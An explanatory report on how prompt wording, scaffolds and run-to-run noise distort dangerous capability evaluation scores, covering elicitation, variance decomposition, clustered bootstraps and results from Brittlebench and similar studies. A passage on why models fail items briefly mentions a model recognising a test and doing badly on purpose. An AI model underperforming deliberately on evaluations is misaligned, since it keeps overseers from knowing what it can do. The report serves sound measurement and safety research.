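# Per-query prompt variance as a source of error in dangerous capability estimates

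## What a dangerous capability score measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks, grade what it produces, and report the share it gets right. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text (the prompt) and generate text in reply. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent groups run them too.

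Dangerous capability tests often look like ordinary AI benchmarks, but their results are used differently. A chemistry benchmark ranks models by how much chemistry they can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, says a dangerous capability evaluation should also show how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but the actor still needs centrifuges. So even a perfectly accurate score is only one input to an estimate of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the step from demonstrated capability to risk as the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons. Before that step, there is a narrower question of whether the score measures the capability accurately.

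### Items, wordings and scaffolds

An item is one question or task in an evaluation, regardless of how evaluators phrase it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example "Is the capital of Laos London, Paris, Rome or Vientiane?" A wording is one particular phrasing and format of an item. Listing the cities in another order or adding an instruction to think before answering creates a new wording of the same item. Batalis points out that many people who could not name the capital unaided would pick it from the list, so the open question and the multiple-choice question test different things. They are therefore arguably two items rather than two wordings of one, though the line is not always sharp.

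Other items require the model to act. Suppose a folder holds a month of a bakery's sales records and a short program that adds them up but gets one week's total wrong. The model has to find the mistake, correct the program and save the right total in a file, which a grading script then checks. A language model cannot open a folder without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It also has a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the scaffold cuts off long files, or the budget runs out before the model has tested its correction, the grading script records a failure even if the model was making good progress. A dangerous version of the task is similar, but has a security hole in a server instead of an arithmetic mistake in a program.

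Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, improving its scaffold, and generating several answers and choosing the best. These techniques don't change what the model learned in its original training, but the institute cites research in which such techniques raised performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

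### How a score feeds a decision

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set out capability thresholds, the levels of ability in areas such as cyberattack that would oblige them to add safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold tends to start as a sentence in ordinary language, which somebody then has to turn into a number. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers name a score on an evaluation for every threat they are worried about. The post concedes that this is hard, and suggests that a developer who cannot find the right number could choose a lower one that triggers a closer look.

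Preliminary evidence can be enough to prompt a developer to act. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company strengthened its monitoring and security against the background of this evidence and a security incident during an earlier evaluation.

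The European Union has a code of practice with the same logic. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code define risk tiers by what a model can do, and release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also keep a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold to allow for measurement error, including under-elicitation. The size of the margin should depend on how far a measured score can fall short of what the model can do, which depends on why models fail items.

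### Why a model fails an item

If the model fails the bakery task, it may lack the ability to follow the program well enough to find the mistake, whatever the prompt.

The model may also refuse to answer. Unlike a question about a bakery's accounts, an item about software vulnerabilities looks a lot like a request for help with an attack, which developers train their models to decline. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related but more awkward problem, in which a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose.

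A model can also fail an evaluation despite having the ability being tested. The prompt may have been ambiguous, so the model solved a slightly different problem, or the grading script may have marked a correct total wrong because it included a currency sign. The rest of this report is mainly about missed ability of this kind, because the choice of wording and scaffold can cause it.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents, makes a similar but not identical distinction between failures in its elicitation guidelines. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small, general fix would remove it. Examples are agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, incorrect automatic scoring, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of token budget left. METR advises evaluators to fix such failures, even in the final test, or to count the runs as successes. "Real" failures,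 such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still count as failures if good-faith efforts to fix them on practice tasks have not worked.

METR counts refusals as spurious failures, since a little further training is likely to remove them. They are still worth separating from missed ability, because a refusal is usually what the developer intended, and an evaluator with enough access can avoid it by testing a version of the model without the refusal training. Missed ability has no comparable workaround. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because rewording a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer, and some subtle refusals are found only when someone reads the transcripts.

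METR also has an in-between category that it calls "tradeoffs", and this one matters a good deal for the present subject. An agent that checks every step may catch a mistake on one task and run out of token budget on another. An instruction to be careful helps in one place and hurts in the other, so no single prompt is right for both. (METR described its categories as informed guesses, and had not yet tested whether failures really fall into these groups. The example is persuasive without that, since the budget is a hard limit.)

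### Three quantities under one name

If no single prompt suits every item, "the model's capability" is ambiguous and may refer to at least three quantities. An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model attempts five items, each worded in three ways, and always gives the same result on the same prompt, which real models do not.

| Item | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
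| 1 | solved | solved | solved |
| 2 | solved | failed | failed |
| 3 | failed | solved | failed |
| 4 | failed | solved | failed |
| 5 | failed | failed | failed |
| Share solved | 40% | 60% | 20% |

An evaluator who picks a wording without much thought can expect a score of 40%, the average of the three columns. This is success under a typical prompt. A more careful evaluator tries all three wordings on the whole test and reports the highest score, which is 60% for wording B. This is success under the best single prompt. The model can also solve item 2, but not with wording B, so with the best wording for each item it solves four of the five, or 80%. Choosing or revising the prompt separately for each question is called per-query elicitation.

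Now suppose that the capability threshold is 70% and the safety margin is 15 percentage points, so the developer acts on any score above 55%. With a score of 40%, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. A score of 60% falls within the margin, and 80% exceeds the threshold, even though the model and the questions are the same in all three cases. The 80% score is not always the right one to use. If the developer chose the 70% threshold with typical prompts in mind, comparing it with a per-query score would also be a mistake. The score and the threshold have to refer to the same quantity, and readers cannot tell from a percentage alone which quantity it measures.

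Ordinary benchmarks reasonably report something like typical-prompt success, because they exist to compare models and a comparison is easier to interpret if every model gets the same prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes comparing models from finding out what a model can do. To find out what a model can do, the network advises evaluators to draw out its best performance, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what it could do with a better one. The network similarly matches mean accuracy to typical performance and worst-case figures to risk assessment.

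A safety claim should be based on the worst case. Someone who wants to misuse a model has one goal at a time and, unlike an evaluator who uses the same prompt for a whole test, can rephrase, split the problem up, or start again. METR's guidelines include users who try many different approaches among the threats worth considering when a company plans to release a model widely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code likewise requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors.

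Safety claims probably need a figure nearer to per-query success, but not equal to it. The 80% in the table comes from an evaluator who knew which answers were right. A user who tries three wordings and gets three different answers needs some way to tell a successful output from a failed one. The bakery's owner can check a total against the till, but checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks. For a user with only these three wordings, 80% is therefore an upper limit, and how close they come to it depends on what they can check.

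Good experimental practice also leads evaluators to measure something other than per-query success. The international network recommends that evaluators refine their prompts on one part of the test items, typically 70–80% of them, and report results only on a separate part that they have not looked at. This is meant to prevent overfitting, in which prompts come to fit the quirks of particular questions and the score overstates what the model can do. The resulting score estimates success under the best single set-up the evaluators found. It measures per-query success only if that set-up includes a step that revises the prompt for each new item. METR's rule about repairing spurious failures during the final test brings the score closer to per-query success, but the rule excludes hints that apply only to one task. If the model needed such a hint, METR counts the failure as real. This limit seems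 sensible, since a prompt that contains half the solution is no longer a wording of the same item.

### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

The model in the table failed item 5 in every wording. We can't tell from the table whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded with a fourth wording. An evaluator who had tried only wordings B and C would also have seen only failures on item 2, which the model can solve.

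One success shows that a model has an ability, while failures show only that the prompts tried did not bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has gone as far as it could. Their example is a test of finding and exploiting security flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Nobody could have predicted these results from the original 5%. However, the case is extreme and involves a scaffold and repeated attempts, so it does not show how much wording alone can change a score.

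*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish a capability score as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and treats a capability claim without those conditions as a claim only about a testing configuration.

A correct answer proves ability only if the model did not guess it or remember it from its training data. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right one time in four. If the question is asked in ten wordings, a model that guesses afresh each time has about a 94% chance of being right at least once. An evaluator who searches for the best wording of every item will therefore also count lucky guesses as successes, so per-query success on a multiple-choice test can badly overstate ability. The bakery task is much less prone to this error, because a model is very unlikely to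 correct a program by chance.

Failing to find a dangerous capability can still be informative. Barnett and Thiergart grant that where the worry is human misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit. If evaluators are better at eliciting capabilities than any likely attacker, perhaps because they can retrain the model or use a version without safeguards, their failure to find one is some evidence about the danger. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of one developer that promises in its framework to use prompt engineering, further training and tools to avoid underestimating its models, but gives no evidence that this would match the efforts of the people it is worried about.

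More trials solve only part of the problem. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the absence of a capability as a statistical claim that the model's success rate is below some safety threshold, and finds that several widely cited negative results rest on too little data to support that claim. More runs would fix this, but repeating a prompt improves the estimate of the success rate only for that prompt. On item 2, an evaluator could run wordings B and C a thousand times each and still conclude that the model cannot do it.

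## Separating wording effects from item difficulty and chance

A benchmark score depends on which items the evaluators choose and how they happen to phrase them. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats these as two random draws, first of an item from the range of things the benchmark should cover, and then of a wording from all the natural ways to phrase that item. Benchmark authors have a fair amount of control over the draw of items but very little over the draw of wordings, because they normally write only one wording per item.

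Jo and Wilson build on classical test theory, an early twentieth-century framework for interpreting test scores. In that theory, an observed score is a true score plus a random error, and the error averages to zero and has nothing to do with ability. This is a tolerable description of people, who mostly slip at random. Language models also respond to phrasing in systematic ways, so the two researchers add a term for it:

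$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The observed score $\phi_i$ on item $i$ is the sum of the model's true success rate $\theta_i$ on that item, the shift $s(x_i)$ due to the particular wording $x_i$, and chance error $\varepsilon_i$. An evaluation that uses only one wording per item can't separate $\theta_i$ from $s(x_i)$. A model that solves an item in 70% of runs might have a true rate of 90% and a wording that lowers its score, or a true rate of 50% and a wording that raises it. More runs with the same wording make the 70% estimate more precise but don't distinguish between these cases.

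Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the wording term averages to zero over the natural wordings of each item. This assumption partly defines capability, since it makes $\theta_i$ the model's success under a typical prompt. It also means that an evaluator who averages over enough independently drawn wordings will recover $\theta_i$. But the wordings in a real benchmark are not drawn independently, because the same few people or the same pipeline wrote all of them. If their style suits a model, the wording effects go in the same direction on many items and don't cancel.

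Averaging over extra wordings helps only up to a point, because the average converges to $\theta_i$ plus any bias the new wordings share. Jo and Wilson offer a proof that this bias is smaller than the original one if the new wordings are closer to the natural distribution. The proof seems a little hasty, because closeness limits how large the bias can be but doesn't guarantee that it has shrunk. Nobody knows the natural distribution either, as Jo and Wilson concede.

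They also measured the size of the problem by testing seven small open models on eight simple tasks, such as deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically. They ran each question 20 times in its original wording and 20 times spread over other wordings. The two averages differed by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. With the original wordings of a rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored above theirs. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two stronger OpenAI models, the gaps were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. Both OpenAI models are well behind current ones, and the rewordings also shuffled the answer options, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not carry over.

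Rewording can accidentally change the item itself. One original question in the paper asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the reworded version offers "bear" or "wear", which both rhyme. That may only be a misprint, but the analysis would count the effect of such an error as a wording effect. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on ratings by language models, Kishore (2026) recommends that two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data.

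### Item difficulty, wording and chance

Suppose that evaluators grade each output as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that the model solves item $i$ in wording $j$, let $p_i$ be the average of those chances over the item's wordings, and let $p$ be the average over all items. The variance of a single graded output then splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(p_i) + \operatorname{E}_i[\operatorname{Var}_j(p_{ij})] + \operatorname{E}_{ij}[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})]$$

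The formula comes from applying the law of total variance twice, once to split the variance between and within items and once to split it between and within wordings. The first term is item difficulty, or how much the items differ in average success rate. The middle term is within-item variance, or how much the success rate on an item changes with its wording. The last term is run-to-run noise, the random variation that remains when the item and wording stay the same.

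The three parts always add up to $p(1-p)$. For a model that scores 50%, the total is 0.25 whatever the reason for its failures, so the score alone does not determine how much each part contributes.

With a single run per prompt, an evaluator can estimate item difficulty but can't separate the effect of wording from chance. If a model solves an item in five of ten wordings, it may always succeed with those five and always fail with the others, or it may have a 50% chance with every wording. Either could produce the same data. A second run of each prompt would help distinguish them, because in the first case the model would repeat its results exactly, and in the second the two runs would agree only about half the time.

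Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability $2p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, so half the disagreement rate estimates the variance due to chance. If the two runs disagree on 10% of prompts, that variance is 0.05. If the total variance of results within an item is 0.15, the remaining 0.10 is due to wording.

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson computed, for each item, how far the result for a single wording typically lay from the item's average, and got values from 10 to 50 percentage points. They appear to have run each wording once, at a setting that makes outputs fairly random. A model that tossed a fair coin on every prompt would also produce 50 points. These values therefore mix wording effects with noise, and probably overstate the wording effects by a good deal.

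Repeated runs measure chance variation only if the model generates a new answer each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which one language model grades another's answers, and planned three runs of every judgment to measure this variation. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical because the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored answers, which made the noise appear to be zero. In a study of wordings, the same fault would make chance differences look like wording effects.

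Setting the temperature to zero can also make a small wording effect look large. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next token is. At zero, a model that would otherwise succeed 55% of the time with one wording and 45% with another may always succeed with the first and always fail with the second. Repeating the runs would not reveal how small the difference was, because the results would no longer vary.

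### Two tables with the same score

Suppose a model attempts four items, each in four wordings, and always gives the same result on the same prompt. With no run-to-run noise, any variance comes from the items or the wordings. In table A, the model succeeds on two items in every wording and fails on the other two in every wording.

| Table A | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Item average |
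|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | solved | solved | solved | solved | 100% |
| Item 2 | solved | solved | solved | solved | 100% |
| Item 3 | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0% |
| Item 4 | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0% |
| Share solved | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In table B, every item succeeds in two wordings and fails in the other two.

| Table B | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Item average |
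|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | solved | solved | failed | failed | 50% |
| Item 2 | failed | failed | solved | solved | 50% |
| Item 3 | solved | failed | solved | failed | 50% |
| Item 4 | failed | solved | failed | solved | 50% |
| Share solved | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models score 50% in every wording, and the total variance is 0.25 in both tables. In table A, all of the variance is between items, whose averages are either 100% or 0%. In table B, every item averages 50%, so all of the variance is within items.

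An evaluator who uses only wording 1 sees two successes and two failures in each table. Switching to wording 2 still gives a score of 50%. The evaluator has to try several wordings and keep the results for each item to see that the model in table B can solve all four items, while the model in table A can solve only two.

Wording can affect scores in two ways. A common shift makes every item easier or harder by the same amount, while an item-by-wording effect helps with some items and hurts with others. Table B contains only the item-by-wording effect. Wording 1 raises items 1 and 3 from their average of 50% to 100% and lowers items 2 and 4 from 50% to 0%. These changes cancel, so the average across items stays at 50% even though the effect on each item is as large as possible.

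### The clustered bootstrap

Once evaluators have several wordings per item, they need an error bar that takes the grouping into account. Results for the same item tend to resemble each other, so sixteen results from four items are worth less than sixteen results from sixteen items. Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap, which works by resampling the data:

1. From the $n$ items in the test, draw $n$ items at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
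2. For each item drawn, average the scores over all of its wordings.
3. Average those item averages to get one estimate of the overall score.
4. Repeat the previous steps many times, say 1,000, and sort the estimates. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

The evaluator resamples whole items rather than single results. In table A, treating all sixteen results as independent would give a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The clustered method gives 25 points, which is right because the data consist of two items that the model can solve and two that it can't. With so few items, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%.

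In table B, every item has the same average, so every resample gives exactly 50% and the interval has zero width. The interval is correct for the average over these wordings, but it is awkward for a safety evaluation because the table most sensitive to wording has the most certain score. A narrow interval around an average is not evidence that rewording makes little difference to single items.

The clustered bootstrap also treats the set of wordings as fixed. If one person wrote all of them and they all bias the score in the same direction, the interval will be centred in the wrong place, and resampling the items more times won't correct it.

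Jo and Wilson suggest using at least three wordings per item, and then as many items as the budget allows. If the items are already fixed, they would use more wordings for items whose results vary more. They advise against repeating each prompt, since the noise averages out as the number of items grows.

Measurements on repeated runs mostly support this. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that between 59% and 95% of the variance on a code benchmark, depending on the model, lies between problems rather than between runs of the same problem. Even unlimited reruns could therefore remove between 5% and 41% of the variance of the average score.

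This advice is for an evaluator who wants the average. An evaluator who wants to know whether the wording causes failures on particular items still needs at least two runs per prompt. A dangerous capability evaluation may well need both kinds of experiment.

### Total evaluation error

Educational researchers handle this kind of problem with generalizability theory, which estimates how far a score from one examiner on one occasion would carry over to other examiners and occasions that would have been equally acceptable. A generalizability study (G-study) first varies the conditions systematically and estimates how much variance each contributes. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to project how precise the score would be under another design, such as one with more wordings and fewer runs.

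In Kishore's example with artificial data, language models grade 120 written requests. Repeated runs of one configuration agree at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which most researchers would call very reliable. Counting the choice of prompt and of model as sources of error lowers the reliability of a single configuration to 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, whereas four prompts with one run each raise it to 0.84.

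Those figures apply when scores are used for ranking. When the actual level of the score matters, the figure for the single configuration is only 0.67. A prompt that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change a ranking, but it can push a score below a fixed threshold. Capability thresholds are fixed levels, so the stricter figure applies to them.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to AI evaluations under the name "total evaluation error". The starting point is a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed choices with random draws. Its core is:

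$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \rho_v + (\alpha\rho)_{iv} + \varepsilon$$

A score $Y$ is the overall mean $\mu$ plus an effect for the item ($\alpha$), an effect for the wording ($\rho$), the item-by-wording effect $(\alpha\rho)$ and run-to-run noise $\varepsilon$. The full version adds effects for temperature ($\tau$) and the language model, and lets each interact with items and wordings. Messing treats items and wordings as random draws because the evaluators could have written others and want to generalize to those. Temperature and language model are fixed effects because evaluators choose them deliberately.

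From the estimated variances, an evaluator can project the variance of the average score for any planned number of items $N$, wordings $V$ and runs per prompt $R$. For one model at one temperature it is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha} + \sigma^2_{\alpha\tau}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\rho} + \sigma^2_{\rho\tau}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\rho}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{NVR}$$

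Each source of variance shrinks only with the numbers underneath it.

| Source of variance | Shrinks with more items | Shrinks with more wordings | Shrinks with more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | yes | no | no |
| Common shift from wording | no | yes | no |
| Item-by-wording effect | yes | yes | no |
| Run-to-run noise | yes | yes | yes |

The remaining two terms describe how temperature changes the effect of an item and the effect of a wording. The first behaves like item difficulty, and the second like the common shift.

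Suppose a test uses one wording style throughout, the common shift between styles has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the item-by-wording variance is the 0.25 from table B. The item-by-wording effect then adds an error of 5 points to the average with 100 items, but only 1 point with 2,500 items. The common shift adds 3 points in both cases. A large test can therefore give a precise average even for a model whose result on every item changes when the item is reworded, because adding items reduces the item-by-wording error in the average without reducing the effect on any one item.

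Adding items may also help less than the formula suggests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found dependence among the items. If items overlap in what they measure, 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent ones.

The terms without an item count have an odd consequence. Most evaluators calculate a standard error from the spread of results across items, and this gets smaller as the test grows. The common shift stays put, so the interval tightens around the wrong value. In a simulation by Messing, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. Adding wording to the statistical model raised this to about 52%, and adding the choice of judge raised it to about 84%. (These numbers illustrate the mechanism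 and are not typical values. For a clear picture, the simulation gave wording, temperature and judge effects of similar size, which the real data did not have.)

### Results on AILuminate and MMLU

Messing tried the method on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. The items were 141 answers to such requests from four models. Three other language models judged whether each answer was safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

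Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, run-to-run noise for 28%, differences between items for 18%, and wording for only about 4%. Doubling the number of items was projected to cut the variance of the average by 39%, and relying on a single judge to increase it by 106%. Using three wordings and three judges without repeats would halve the standard error of the usual one-wording, one-judge design, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and lower the standard error by only another 3%.

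The 4% describes how sensitive the grading is to wording, because the study varied the instructions to the judge and left the requests to the tested models alone. It doesn't show how much rewording a hazardous request would change safety results. The percentages also depend on the scale of the analysis. The judges rated 94% of answers safe, and when Messing repeated the analysis in log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, disagreement between judges rose from 44% to 87% of the variance.

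The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are more relevant to wording because its prompts went to the models under test. On 200 questions and three models, differences between questions within a subject made up 43% of the variance. Differences in which questions each model could answer made up 21%, run-to-run noise 20%, and the common shift from wording less than 1%. That leaves about 15% for everything else, including any item-by-wording effect. One would expect a small common shift in both table A and table B, so it does not settle how much wording matters on single questions.

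The wording figures may also be too low, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings from one starting instruction, and they may resemble each other more than wordings by different people would. Messing therefore calls the figures a lower bound. Brittlebench, which Messing cites, attributes up to half of the variance in performance to rewordings that keep the meaning.

The ordinary standard errors were 43% smaller than the corrected ones on AILuminate and 57% smaller on MMLU. If an evaluator reports a score of 60% plus or minus 4 points, the corrected margin would be about 7 points at the AILuminate rate or about 9 at the MMLU rate. In the earlier example, where the developer acts on any score above 55%, the reported interval is entirely above that threshold, but both corrected intervals extend below it.

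However, wording accounts for only part of the shortfall. The corrected interval for MMLU also allows for variation between models, which is irrelevant to a developer evaluating only one. For each MMLU model taken separately, the ordinary interval still contained the true average 93% of the time, close to the intended 95%, because wording had little effect on the average for two of the three models. The shortfall is a good reason to distrust ordinary error bars in general, but it doesn't justify doubling every published interval.

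The projections improved the use of a fixed budget. On MMLU, the plan was to add items first, then add wordings once all 200 items were in use. This halved the error compared with the usual approach of using one wording. Running each question three times wasted two-thirds of the budget.

Unmeasured variance also lets developers get a better result by choosing which configuration to report. In another simulation by Messing, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5 without any improvement in the model. On a dangerous capability test, developers would instead be tempted to report the configuration with the lowest score.

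To find out which source of variation is largest, Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs of each prompt, or 450 runs. That many runs is easy with multiple-choice questions but hard with hacking tasks that each take an AI agent hours. Three wordings also give only a rough estimate of the common shift, and Kishore suggests six to ten.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

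Official guidance has begun to adopt similar statistics, though without the part about wording. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions of a similar kind.

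Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may have the same point estimate but different error bars. In table A, the benchmark accuracy over the four items is exactly 50%, with no error, because the model never changes its answers. The generalized accuracy is also about 50%, but with a standard error of 25 points, since another four items might have been much easier or harder. Safety claims are usually about generalized accuracy, because an attacker is unlikely to ask exactly the questions in the test.

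Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which relate the chance of success to the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the questions as draws from a larger population. They tested the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions hold, the approach gives estimates similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals.

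The method also separates variance between questions from variance within each question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, compares two sets of reasoning problems, word problems about small tables of data and questions about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models scored about 83% on both sets. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance varied more across table problems than across logic problems. Tables A and B also show equal averages with different causes.

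The resemblance is limited, because the NIST summary uses "within-question" for inconsistency on the same question and does not name wording as a source of it. Messing's comparison of statistical frameworks also lists the NIST model as having two variance components and no measure of prompt sensitivity. If evaluators repeat each question in only one wording, the within-question component is just run-to-run noise. Under wording 1 of table B, the model always solves two questions and never solves two others, so the method would attribute all the variance to differences between questions, exactly as in table A.

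The estimates of question difficulty have the same problem. NIST found that the difficulty of graduate-level science questions for the 22 models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The agency suggests that humans and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate. Since each question had only one wording, the models might also have answered some of the hard questions if they had been worded differently.

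## How much wording changes the answer to the same question

Early studies measured very large wording effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the format of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and separators, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from Meta. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested mainly open models with at most 15 billion parameters, with a smaller test of a few OpenAI models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%.

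Those models are very weak by current standards, and for many tasks Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Later studies with stronger models and more careful grading generally find that paraphrasing a question moves average scores by a few points but changes the result on a much larger share of individual questions.

### Brittlebench

One of the broadest of these tests comes from a group mostly at Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of well-known benchmarks in four ways:

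- Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, split or merge words, or drop common words such as "the".
- Padding puts a few spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

A change counted as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information a reader would need. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes and found five failures, so 99.8% passed. Three experts labelled a smaller set, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. The few failures involved words or symbols that express a question's logic, such as "greater than".

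A reworded prompt can keep its meaning and still be unlike anything a user would write. For example, the typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo by default, and few people make that many typos.

The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table gives results for five of the eight main models. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of that kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

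| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst variants, so a typical change lowers the score less. Inserting runs of spaces at random points in the text lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, but adding spaces around punctuation marks lowered it by only 0.2 points. Adding spaces before and after the whole prompt raised it by 1.5 points.

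Paraphrasing hardly changed the averages, except for GPT-5, which dropped 5.7 points. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4. GPT-5 ran in its minimal reasoning mode, so Romanou and colleagues treat its results as a lower bound on its robustness to altered prompts. They also suggest that paraphrases written by language models may be an easy test, because these models tend to standardise wording.

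Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With all the models' results combined, they made up more than half on MMLU and GPQA. They ran each prompt only once, so this share includes run-to-run noise and is an upper limit on the effect of changing the prompt. It also depends on which changes they chose, since more destructive ones would have produced a larger share.

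Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of wording changes. Three of the most harmful word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.38 points when it was asked to reason before answering and by 2.79 points when it was not. GPT-5, used as a grader, rated the written reasoning slightly worse with the altered prompts, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

The drops were much larger when models had to write code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. This is an extreme case of missed ability, and a human user could probably recover much of it by deleting the spaces.

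### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. For the multiple-choice tests, they first used log-likelihood scoring, a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options and ignores what it would write. They then had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

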